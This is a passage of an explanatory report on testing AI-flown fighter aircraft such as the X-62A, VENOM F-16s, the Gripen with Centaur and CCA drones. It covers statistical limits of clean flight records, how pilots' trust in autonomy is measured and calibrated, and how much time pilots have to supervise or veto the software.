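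The AI completed 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed didn't release the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and it didn't describe how hard the T-38 tried to get away. HAVE HEAT is still the best public evidence from the X-62A that learned software can act on real, noisy sensor data, but the data came from one sensor. A fighter pilot also has to combine radar, warning receivers and other pilots' reports, which may disagree.

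The Air Force is fitting the X-62A with a new radar and plans more elaborate test flights in early 2027.

### An F-16 with ordinary sensors

DARPA has moved on to F-16s closer to the ones in service. Engineers fitted a handful with a kit called VENOM, which lets a pilot hand control to the AI and take it back with a switch. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. Pilots first flew the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they were safe, and an AI agent flew one in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. On that first AI flight, a test pilot took off, gave the agent control, and took it back to land.

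So far this shows only that an agent can control the aircraft. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who ran the Test Pilot School during the X-62A dogfights and then managed this programme for DARPA, told Aerospace America that the agents will have the same sensors and the same gaps in their knowledge as operational pilots. The planned tests begin with dogfights and move on to single opponents at growing distances, after which the agents will fight in pairs and finally in fours. A new human pilot may take one to two years to become proficient at four against four. The agents will also face electronic warfare. DARPA declined to name the companies that built the agents.

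Fighting in pairs will matter most for teamwork, because an agent will have to communicate with another aircraft, divide up targets with it and stay out of its way. When announcing the July flight, Valpiani said that many hard questions remained about how trustworthy AI is in the confusion of combat (DARPA, 2026).

### Centaur in a Gripen

The closest European equivalent tested AI in long-range combat, where the opponents are too far apart to see each other. The Swedish manufacturer Saab installed Helsing's Centaur software in a Gripen E and announced that the jet had made three flights with it between 28 May and 3 June 2025. On the third, the jet faced a crewed Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and signalled to its pilot when to fire simulated missiles, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

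Saab varied the starting distances, speeds and angles of approach. The Gripen E's own sensors tracked the target, and a radar aircraft supplied extra information to both sides. In some runs the testers cut off the command-and-control data to see whether Centaur could manage without it, which was a useful test of sensing because data links fail in combat. Saab published no score, but its chief innovation officer, the test pilot Marcus Wandt, said it is "not a given" that a human would beat an opponent with AI support.

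Accounts differ on whether Centaur, an AI system, flew the Gripen E itself. *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (Joint Forces News, 2025), a reprint of Saab's release, describes three real flights in which control passed to Centaur. *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (Shephard Media, 2025) reports that the first two took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. Saab's account probably deserves more weight because Saab ran the flights, though the company also has an interest in the more impressive story. The difference matters because a pilot who flies the commands by hand can refuse any of them before the jet moves, while one who has given up control can only correct a manoeuvre after it has begun.

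Either way, the pilot and the software shared a task. The software advised on the shot and the pilot took it. But Saab did not report what else the pilot was doing, so it isn't clear how well this would work for a busy pilot.

### Giving orders to an uncrewed jet

Other tests have put the pilot and the AI in separate aircraft. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* describes a training exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones. Hodges credited the flight with reducing the pilots' workload but gave no measurements. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older drone that often stands in for CCA, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*.

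The CCA prototypes reached this stage more slowly. Crewed fighters flew alongside both prototypes in the summer of 2026 but didn't control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The F-22 pilot gave orders to a YFQ-44A in early October. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or the software it used (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

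This flight tested whether the jet would follow a pilot's orders, which none of the flights with a pilot aboard had tested. The public knows that the jet followed some orders, but not how many the pilot gave or whether any were difficult. Flying to a named point is much easier than breaking off an attack halfway through because the plan has changed. How long the pilot spent looking at a screen also matters. The F-22 pilot directed one uncrewed jet, fewer than the pilots at Eglin did and well below the three to eight in past proposals.

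### How much does a clean record prove?

A short record without accidents or takeovers is encouraging but only weak evidence of safety, though officials often cite it as a reason for confidence.

Suppose that none of the 21 X-62A flights involved a failure, which could mean that the safety pilot had to take over to prevent an accident. This assumption goes further than Kohler's statement about the dogfights. Suppose also that the flights were independent and that each had the same chance of failure, *p*. The chance of one flight without a failure is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of 21 in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹.

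Statisticians commonly look for the highest failure rate that the record hasn't made implausible. By convention, they draw the line where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13

After 21 flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 13%, or more than one flight in eight. The true rate may be far lower, but 21 flights are too few to establish that. Software that failed on one flight in twenty would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing 21 flights without a failure.

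For longer records, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of flights without a failure. Testers therefore need about 300 such flights to show a failure rate below 1%, and about 300,000 to show one below 1 in 100,000. At the X-62A's pace of 21 flights in under a year, 300,000 flights would take over 10,000 years. A fleet of 500 CCA, the Air Force's goal for 2032, would take 600 days if each aircraft flew once a day, but pilots would be relying on the aircraft throughout that time without the proof. The programme also couldn't start from a clean record, because a YFQ-42A has already crashed.

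The flights were not fully independent or identical. If all 27 HAVE HEAT intercepts succeeded at the first attempt and counted as separate trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. But intercepts on the same flight shared an aircraft, a sensor and the day's weather. If the software tracks badly in haze, it could fail every time on a hazy day and never on a clear one. At the other extreme, counting each flight as a single trial leaves only eight trials and raises the bound to 31%. Conditions also differed by design in the X-62A dogfights, where the crews left the riskier attacks until last. This is good test practice, but it makes the early flights weaker evidence about the later, harder ones.

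### The software keeps changing

The calculation assumes that every flight tested the same thing. In the X-62A programme, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, sometimes making changes within a day. If each flight used a new version and we count only flights of the final version, its record is one clean flight. The same formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative.

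That is too harsh, because most of the code carries over between versions and engineers usually change software to fix something. If they alter how a display shows fuel, the evidence from earlier flights about turning remains useful. But it is hard to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. With hand-written code, engineers can identify the lines they changed and trace what depends on them. If they retrain a neural network to improve its defensive turns, many of its weights may change at once, and its behaviour in an attack may change too. So the upper bound for the newest version lies between 13% and 95%, and nobody can calculate exactly where.

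The problem will be worse for CCA because the Air Force intends to update mission software often. The YFQ-44A can also switch between two companies' software in mid-flight, so its total number of flights doesn't show how much each product has flown. If the Air Force updated all 500 jets every night and each flew no more than once a day, each version would have at most 500 flights. Even with no failures, that would only be enough to show a failure rate below about 0.6%. Rapid updates would therefore prevent any one version from building a long record.

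### Filling the gap with simulation

No programme can make 300,000 flights before entering service, so developers rely mostly on simulation. Lockheed ran billions of simulated missions for HAVE REMY. Helsing's Antoine Bordes told TWZ that Centaur gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's experience within a few hours. By the same shortcut, a million simulated flights without a failure would put the failure rate in the simulator below 3 in a million.

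Before a real flight, developers usually train agents in fast, simple simulators and choose the best ones in slower, more realistic simulators. They may then connect the actual flight computer to a simulator, so that it has to process artificial signals in real time. The Air Force used this hardware-in-the-loop testing to prepare the agents that flew the XQ-58A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. For HAVE REMY, the test pilot students also sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres planned for the real jet.

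The flights then serve mainly to check the simulator. During a missile-evasion run, engineers can compare the jet's real path with the predicted one many times a second, which is much more informative than recording only that nothing went wrong. If the paths differ, they adjust the simulator until it reproduces the real one, correct the software, test it again and fly the new version. Lockheed's team could do this within hours. If the predictions are accurate across a wide range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres, engineers have more reason to trust them for flights nobody has made.

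This method is sound, and it makes 21 flights much stronger evidence than the 13% figure implies. But it misses failures whose causes aren't in the simulator. If one real flight in 1,000 involves something the designers left out, such as an unfamiliar kind of jamming, and the software fails in half of those cases, it will fail on one flight in 2,000 for this reason alone. That is 50 times the target of 1 in 100,000, and a billion more simulated missions won't reveal it. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Fortune that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". That understates how well today's simulators model ordinary manoeuvring, but it is closer to the truth for sensors in combat, where an enemy is trying to create conditions the designers didn't expect.

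Simulation is also much slower when a person is involved, because a pilot gets tired and can fly only a few missions a day, while an agent can fly a billion overnight. Evidence on how pilots respond to the software therefore has to come from much smaller experiments.

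## Do pilots trust these systems by the right amount?

The DARPA programme behind the X-62A dogfights, announced in 2019, set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust in combat software (Defense One, 2019). Calibrating trust conflicts with increasing it if a pilot already trusts the software too much. Experiments since then suggest that pilots' trust rises when a system performs much better and falls when it performs much worse, but they have not yet shown that pilots trust a learned policy by the right amount in air combat.

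### A test for too much or too little

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a simple test of whether a pilot trusts software by the right amount. The test, from Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), compares three probabilities of doing a task successfully: the software's actual chance, the chance the pilot thinks it has, and the pilot's own chance without it. A pilot overtrusts the software if they think it is more likely to succeed than they are when it is actually less likely, and undertrusts it in the reverse case.

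Suppose a pilot can escape a certain attack 80% of the time. The pilot overtrusts the software by leaving it in control because they think it escapes 90% of the time, when it actually escapes 70%. Undertrust would be taking over from software that escapes 90% of the time because the pilot thinks it escapes only 70%.

Judging whether a pilot trusts the software by the right amount requires knowing how often it really succeeds in a given situation, which a few dozen flights can't establish. A study that measures only what the pilot thinks can detect a change in trust, but not whether the change was an improvement.

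### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react (reviewed in Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*).

| Measure | What researchers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the task | How dependable or predictable the person found the system | Changes during the task |
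| Rating during the task | A number, often from 1 to 5, every minute or so | Faster changes, and the reasons for them |
| Eye movements | Where the person looks, and for how long | Whether a glance means doubt or routine care |
| Workload | Reported effort, heart rate or pupil size | Whether the effort has anything to do with trust |
| Takeovers | How often the pilot takes back control | Why they did, and what they thought when they didn't |

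Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust. But *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026) warns that ratings made after a task can miss rapid changes in trust, and that memory and the task's outcome can bias them. A pilot who wins a simulated fight may remember trusting the software throughout, even if they nearly switched it off. Many questionnaires also do not separate users' attitude towards a system from their intention to use it, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026).

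Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tried to narrow this gap with a trust rating that people could update while they worked. Twenty-eight participants directed simulated drones looking for tornado survivors, and could accept the software's suggested routes, inspect them first or reject them. When participants reported high trust, they were more likely to behave as if they trusted the system, which suggests that the ratings had some validity. But a pilot in a dogfight may not have a free hand or the time to think about a rating.

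Eye tracking could estimate trust without interrupting anyone. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) analysed eye movements from 22 of the same participants. In the half-minute before a low rating, people's gaze tended to spread more widely over the screen. The researchers then trained models to recognise low trust from gaze alone. The best model identified every case of low trust. Its overall accuracy was 76%, and 76% of its low-trust predictions were correct. A program that always predicted low trust would get the same scores if 76% of the cases were low. The models also needed training data from the person whose trust they were estimating.

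Workload is even harder to interpret. Hartzler and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can lead people to rely more on a system that doesn't warrant it. A busy pilot may therefore check the software less even if their trust in it hasn't grown.

Takeovers are the measure most relevant to safety, but they measure trust only indirectly. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) notes that workload and risk also affect whether people use a system. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people's stated trust differed considerably from their behaviour. A count of takeovers could also mislead. In the X-62A dogfights, the safety pilots never took over, which would count as perfect trust, even though their job was to be ready to distrust the software at any moment.

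### Nine pilots in live dogfights

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment to combine several of these measures in real dogfights. Nine pilots took part in nine short combat scenarios in flight. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft while the pilot monitored it and worked on a separate mission-management task, as pilots would in operational use.

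The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and performance on the other task. They found three possible signs of trust that they could compute during the flight: how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working. The researchers checked these signs against the pilots' own reports of trust.

The experiment made trust easier to measure, but it didn't show whether the pilots had the right amount. Highland and colleagues left sorting the results into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust to later work. Suppose two pilots each disengage the agent twice, one because it is diving towards the ground and the other because it is flying an odd but safe manoeuvre. Their counts are identical, but only the first pilot judged the agent correctly. To tell these pilots apart, researchers have to record what the agent was about to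 do as well as what the pilot did.

### One unreliable aircraft among four

A pilot directing several CCA has to decide how much to trust each one. Earlier laboratory studies found that one unreliable device could reduce people's trust in reliable ones beside it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Dolan (2024) reported in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether this happens to fighter pilots.

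Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. They monitored four simulated CCA, reported any odd behaviour, and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft was unreliable. According to Mator and Piper's design slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, this aircraft fell behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset.

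Each pilot therefore assessed 24 aircraft. Four were unreliable, twelve were reliable but flew with an unreliable one, and eight were in groups without errors. The unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the others, but it did increase the pilots' workload. The researchers also gave some of the aircraft different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, in case this helped pilots distinguish between them. This had no detectable effect.

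The pilots distinguished between good and bad aircraft, which is some evidence of calibrated trust. The task made that fairly easy, though, because pilots could see a jet fall out of formation, and the controller identified it for anyone who missed it. An error in how the software chooses targets might give no visible sign until it was too late.

It also isn't always right to keep trusting the other three. They were reliable in this simulation, but real CCA may all run the same software. Suppose the pilot thinks the lag is equally likely to have come from a worn part in one jet or a bug in all four. Each of the others has a 2% chance of lagging if it was the part and a 30% chance if it was the bug, so the pilot's estimate for each should rise to 16%, the average of the two. Pilots who still assumed 2% would be overtrusting them, even though they would have looked well calibrated in this experiment.

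Lyons cautioned that this was one study with a small sample, and that other researchers needed to replicate it.

### Good and bad advice in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) controlled more precisely how trustworthy the system was. Twenty-eight people, half of them pilots, flew an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCA. Their mission was to destroy enemy air-defence sites and ignore decoys. For each of five possible targets, the tablet combined the CCA's sensor data into a confidence score. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack, but participants could check it against each aircraft's data. After each decision, they received a report on whether the target was real.

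Everyone flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. They could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and the rating panel blinked after 45 seconds as a reminder. The missions differed in how many recommendations were correct and in what order:

| Recommendations | Share correct | Participants' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Five good | 100% | High |
| Three good, then two bad | 60% | High |
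| Three bad, then two good | 40% | Low |
| Five bad | 0% | Low |

Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad advice. Participants also identified more targets correctly when the advice was mostly good. This experiment gives the clearest evidence of the four that trust responds to performance, because the researchers controlled how good the advice was.

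The level of trust was less well calibrated. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between the missions with 100% and 60% correct advice, but it did differ between those with 60% and 40%. Trust based on each system's accuracy should have differed more between 100% and 60%. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy had little effect on it. Trust reset at the start of the next mission.

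The anchoring result is tentative because the comparison used averages for whole missions. The advice changed only for the last two targets, so a late drop in trust would have been hard to detect. If the effect is real, an enemy could exploit it by presenting a few obvious decoys first, then convincing ones once the pilot had stopped checking.

The experiment also showed that trust is difficult to measure from the body. The researchers lost much of the data from participants' wristbands, partly through their own errors and partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal. The remaining heart-rate data shifted slightly around when pilots learned whether they had been right. The shift was less than a tenth of the usual variation, far too small to reveal how much an individual pilot trusted the system.

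### Guiding the pilot's attention

If pilots don't adjust their trust enough on their own, a cockpit system might help. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing other work. Pilots flew in real aircraft during air combat manoeuvres and worked on related tasks, with and without the system. The autonomous agent's control of the aircraft was simulated. With the system, pilots performed their tasks better, reported a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more.

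The first two results are clearly good. Higher trust is good only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before, or if the attention system made the agent safer to rely on. The system could plausibly do this, because a pilot who looks up at the right moment will catch more errors. But pilots might also start looking up only when prompted, and would then miss any error that the system missed.

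Researchers could distinguish higher trust from better-calibrated trust by testing a good agent and a bad one. Suppose pilots' average trust is 3 out of 5 for both agents. If the attention system raises it to 4 for both, the pilots only trust more. If it raises trust to 4 for the good agent and lowers it to 2 for the bad one, the pilots are better calibrated. The published result, that overall trust increased, is compatible with either.

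Military descriptions of this research can blur the distinction between increasing pilots' trust and getting it to the right level. *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* (Kohler, 2024) describes Have Fortitude, which flew modified L-29 training jets at Edwards, as "aimed at developing trust in autonomy". Developing trust is a sensible goal when software deserves more trust than it gets, but pilots also need to know when to trust it less.

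### Showing the software's confidence

Another approach is to show pilots how confident the system is. Taylor describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which people saw a system's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Their trust was better calibrated than that of people who knew only the system's overall reliability. This makes sense because a system's reliability can vary widely between situations.

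Taylor's team built a version for dogfights in a virtual-reality headset. It showed whether the autonomy classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. It also estimated the chance of winning within 30 seconds, and was meant to warn of hard turns a few seconds before they happened. Such a warning might have helped the crew in the HAVE REMY tests when an unexpected push lifted them out of their seats.

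Pilots found the offensive–defensive indicator useful, although some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. Of the other two features, the chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably, and the turn warning wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated the display. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the team had to slow the display enough for people to follow.

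A confidence display can also mislead. Scielzo and Lin's tablet showed a precise-looking score even when the score was wrong. A learned policy may also be overconfident in a situation unlike any in its training, so Taylor's design used a separate assessor, rather than the policy itself, to estimate the chance of winning. The assessor would still need experience of similar fights.

Showing more information can also make the pilot's job harder. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a set of simultaneous computer tasks, some of which automation could take over. The aviators' workload increased when displays explained what the automation was doing and why, but their trust did not increase significantly. Letting the aviators choose when to hand over a task, instead of having the system take it, helped them calibrate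 their reliance and reduced unnecessary monitoring.

Vogl and colleagues recommend simple displays by default, with explanations available when aviators need them. This fits reasonably well with Smith and Schnell's result, because it should take a pilot less effort to look where they are guided than to read more information. However, the Army experiment used desk-based tasks, and a fighter pilot will not always have time to choose when to hand over control.

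### Who took part, and what was at stake

Between them, Highland, Lyons, and Scielzo and Lin tested only 36 pilots. Small samples can detect large effects, but they can easily miss smaller ones or a minority of people who behave differently. Even if all 13 of Lyons's pilots had kept their trust in the reliable aircraft, up to about 21% of fighter pilots could still lose trust in them, by the same calculation as for flights without a failure. A share that large would matter to an air force with hundreds of pilots.

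The participants also weren't typical of the pilots who will fly with CCA. Those in Scielzo and Lin's experiment averaged 50 years old, and Lyons's participants included retired pilots. Older pilots have spent more years with automation that failed in familiar ways. That experience may help them judge ordinary faults without preparing them for a learned policy.

A larger trial of an AI adviser may help with the problem of small samples. Twenty-four student test pilots flew a Learjet with and without software that searches technical manuals during an emergency, but researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI*. The trial was designed to measure workload, decisions and diagnosis, so its results may not show much about trust.

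The pilots in the simulators weren't risking their lives. Those in the live flights faced the ordinary dangers of flying close to other aircraft, but no one was trying to shoot them down. Mortal danger could raise or lower a pilot's trust in the software. A frightened pilot might take the controls at the first odd manoeuvre, or might leave the software flying because it seems to be the only thing keeping them alive. Researchers can't ethically put pilots in that much danger to find out which, so air forces will have to infer it from exercises and, eventually, from combat.

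### When is a check worth making?

Even with perfectly calibrated trust, a pilot still has to decide whether to check a particular piece of advice. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *c* the cost of checking it and *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches. Assume that a check always catches an error. Relying on the advice unchecked then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while checking costs *c* every time. The pilot should rely on it unchecked only when:

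(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*

For example, let an uncaught error cost 100 and a check cost 2:

- **If the advice is right 95% of the time**, relying on it costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average. This is more than 2, so the pilot should check.
- **If the advice is right 99% of the time**, relying on it costs 0.01 × 100 = 1. This is less than 2, so the pilot should rely on it.

The break-even point is 98%. Both systems would seem reliable from the cockpit. As with the flight tests, a short record without errors is not enough to tell them apart, and a pilot who has seen twenty good recommendations in a row could easily be flying with either.

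In this example, overtrust adds three times as much loss as undertrust. A pilot who treats the 95% system as if it were the 99% one will stop checking and lose an average of 5 per decision instead of 2. A pilot who makes the opposite mistake will keep checking and lose 2 instead of 1. Overtrust also feels better for most of the flight, because 19 out of 20 unchecked recommendations turn out fine.

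This calculation can reveal overtrust that Okamura and Yamada's test would miss. If the pilot alone would be right only 80% of the time, it makes sense to use either system, so the test finds no problem. But the pilot should supervise only one of them.

The same calculation can be applied to the 80% threshold in Scielzo and Lin's experiment. If a score of 80% meant an 80% chance of being right, the expected loss from following it unchecked would be 20 on this scale, ten times the loss from checking. A threshold for recommending an attack therefore shouldn't also be used as the threshold for attacking without a check.

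Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only 30% of them, its average benefit on the 95% system is 1.5, which is less than the burden of checking. Skipping the check is then reasonable, but only because the check is poor. The pilot would do better to find a more effective check or not use the advice.

### The threshold moves during a flight

The consequences of an error change from minute to minute, so the amount of checking should change too. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. The aircraft was a two-seat light aeroplane that could fly itself with or without a pilot aboard. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings from about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. They estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. They expected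 a person to intervene when they had less trust than they needed.

The crew needed very little trust in the system while the aircraft was taxiing. They needed more during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and the most during landing. Between take-off and landing, trust grew slowly as the software held its course more precisely than the pilot could.

Some reactions had little to do with safety. One pilot sometimes took over during taxiing because the software drove too gently. A sudden nose dip just after take-off reduced trust even if it was safe. In tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, pilots accepted more violent motion when they were flying than when the software was flying, although they knew the software had finer control.

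These are recollections from five people testing a slow aeroplane, and most of the people who wrote the paper worked for the company developing the system. Still, the case study helps explain why counting takeovers is a misleading way to measure trust. Suppose a pilot's trust is 0.7 throughout a flight, and they need a trust of 0.3 to leave the system in control while cruising but 0.8 while landing. They will take over before landing even though their trust has not fallen.

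The reliance rule supports this behaviour. If the penalty for a check stays at 2 but the penalty for an uncaught error rises to 400, the break-even point rises from 98% to 99.5%. A pilot who watches the same software more closely near the ground is being consistent, because an error there leaves less room to recover.

### Checks cost most when errors matter most

Time pressure complicates this because it also changes how much a pilot gives up by diverting attention to a check. Two seconds spent looking at a tablet hardly matter on a quiet patrol, but with a missile approaching, the pilot may need them to see it and turn.

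In a fight, pilots tend to be busiest when an error would be most dangerous. Suppose the harm from stopping to check rises from 2 to 10, while the harm from an uncaught error stays at 100. The pilot should now rely on the 95% accurate system without checking, because the expected harm from its errors is 5, which is less than 10. If the fight is also unlike the software's training and its accuracy falls to 92%, the expected harm rises to 8, so the pilot still shouldn't check. Given these numbers, the pilot is right to supervise the software less closely than on the quiet patrol, even though it is now less accurate.

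If an uncaught error also does twice as much harm, the harm from relying on the system without checking rises to 16, and a check is worthwhile again. But the pilot may not have time for one, since a check that takes three seconds can't prevent a collision two seconds away.

During such a fight, a pilot may trust the software less but have no time to act on that distrust. An eye tracker would record fewer glances at the software, which a researcher might mistake for greater trust. Experiments without much time pressure could therefore mislead researchers about how pilots will behave in combat. Scielzo and Lin tried to add pressure with fishing boats that turned hostile, but thought this might not have been demanding enough.

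Engineers can make checks easier by replacing a screen of data with a cue pilots can read at a glance. Pilots can also decide before the flight which kinds of advice they will follow without checking and which they will reject if they have no time to check.

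## Can a pilot supervise AI at fighter speed?

A pilot can decide before a flight which advice to check, but this helps only with errors the pilot has time to correct. That time depends on how far apart the aircraft are and how fast they are closing.

### From sixteen seconds to one

According to U.S. Air Force figures, the jets in the X-62A dogfights flew within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph (1,760 feet per second) was the closing speed, that left 1.14 seconds before a collision. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) described the jets as flying at "up to" 1,200 mph, so that may not have been the closing speed. Two jets flying head-on at 1,200 mph each would have had only 0.57 seconds.

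Longer distances give a pilot more time, but two jets flying head-on at 550 mph each, starting five miles apart, still meet in about 16 seconds. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), a guide from the US civil aviation regulator, uses US Navy safety data to list typical times for a pilot who meets another aircraft on a collision course.

| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds left before the jets meet |
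|---|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 | 16.3 |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Decide which way to turn | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The pilot's jet therefore starts to turn when the other aircraft is about 1.2 miles away. The pilot spends nine of the 12.5 seconds understanding the situation and deciding what to do, so quicker hands or a more agile jet would save little time. A pilot who was reading an instrument panel needs another second or two to refocus on the distance. The FAA also describes a "blossom effect", in which an aircraft on a collision course seems almost motionless for a long time and then suddenly appears to grow.

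These times are for a pilot caught by surprise. In a planned dogfight, the pilot knows where the opponent is and can decide in advance which way to break off. If the pilot needs only the 0.4 seconds for moving the controls, and we assume the fighter responds in half a second, the total is 0.9 seconds. At 2,000 feet, that leaves less than a quarter of a second to notice that the software has turned the wrong way. The safety pilots in the X-62A could have stopped an attack that was going wrong while the aircraft were still far apart. At the closest point, they must have depended mostly on the safety algorithms and on limits the team had set before take-off.

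### Which decisions can a pilot veto?

A veto is useful only if the pilot can notice the problem, understand it, decide and act, and the aircraft can respond, before the harm occurs. Some decisions leave too little time for this.

| Decision | Time available | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| The next control command | 0.02 seconds, in Lockheed's dogfighting software | The software |
| How to avoid a collision from 2,000 feet, nose to nose | About 1 second | Engineers and pilots, before the flight |
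| Whether to break off a head-on approach from five miles | About 16 seconds | The pilot, if they see the problem in the first four seconds |
| Whether to recall a CCA that has left its patrol area 40 km away | Perhaps a minute | The pilot |
| Routes, no-fly zones and altitude limits | Hours | Pilots and planners, before the flight |

Safety also depends on what the aircraft does if the pilot doesn't answer. If a CCA needs to cross in front of the pilot's jet and waits for permission, a missed message delays the crossing. If it instead crosses unless the pilot objects, a missed message could cause a collision. Waiting is the safer default here, but the wrong one for a CCA that has to dodge a missile.

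In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) accepts that people may authorise an emergency action in advance. Midwood would require engineers to certify the action and limit its scope, and the system to announce it clearly and record it. Independent limits that act faster than people rely on the same kind of advance permission.

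The US Navy is also moving some routine decisions to before take-off. In September 2026, its planners wrote a mission plan setting out what an MQ-20 drone should do and when, sent it to the drone, and watched the drone carry it out. The programme's manager said this could reduce the burden on operators (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). It reduces the burden most when the enemy does what the planners expected, because otherwise someone has to change the plan in flight, when the pilot will probably be busy.

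### Watching something that rarely fails

Even sixteen seconds is enough only if the pilot looks early enough. In the head-on example, the pilot has to see the other jet within the first 3.9 seconds. A pilot who looks at that part of the sky once every 20 seconds has a 3.9 ÷ 20, or about 19.5%, chance of looking in time. Looking every 10 seconds doubles the chance to about 39%, but it also interrupts the pilot's other tasks twice as often.

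Pilots have little reason to check software often when it works. A pilot will remember the last serious error if the software makes one on every tenth flight, but if it makes one in a thousand flights, most pilots will have found nothing wrong for months, and their attention will drift to tasks that visibly need it. Midwood warns that automation can leave people responsible for rare interventions with little time to make them, and that overtrust leads to less monitoring and later intervention. Too little work can also make people less engaged. Improving the software can therefore make the pilot a worse backup, although the team may still be safer because it needs the backup less often.

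Research on people supervising several drones suggests that lapses in awareness reduce the number they can control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used a simulation to estimate how many drones one person could control. Their estimates fell by up to 67% when they counted the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Drones waited mainly because operators had lost track of the situation and hadn't realised that a drone needed them.

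Cummings and Mitchell also looked at management by exception, in which the software carries on unless the operator objects. The drones should then rarely have to wait for an answer, but lost awareness alone still reduced the number of drones a person could control by 36%. The operators were supervising drones remotely, without flying an aircraft themselves, so the percentages may not apply in a cockpit. But fighter pilots would probably lose awareness too, and they have more to distract them.

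After noticing a problem, a pilot who hasn't been flying has to rebuild a picture of the situation before taking over. Suppose software is flying the pilot's own jet in a dogfight while the pilot reads a tablet for 20 seconds. At 15 degrees per second, the jet could turn 300 degrees in that time. When the pilot looks up, they have to work out which way is up, how high and fast they are, where the opponent and friendly jets have gone, and what the software's maneuver was meant to achieve. They may be doing this while the force of the turn presses them into the seat. The nine seconds for understanding and deciding in the FAA's table are for a pilot who has only one other aircraft to consider and is presumably already flying their own.

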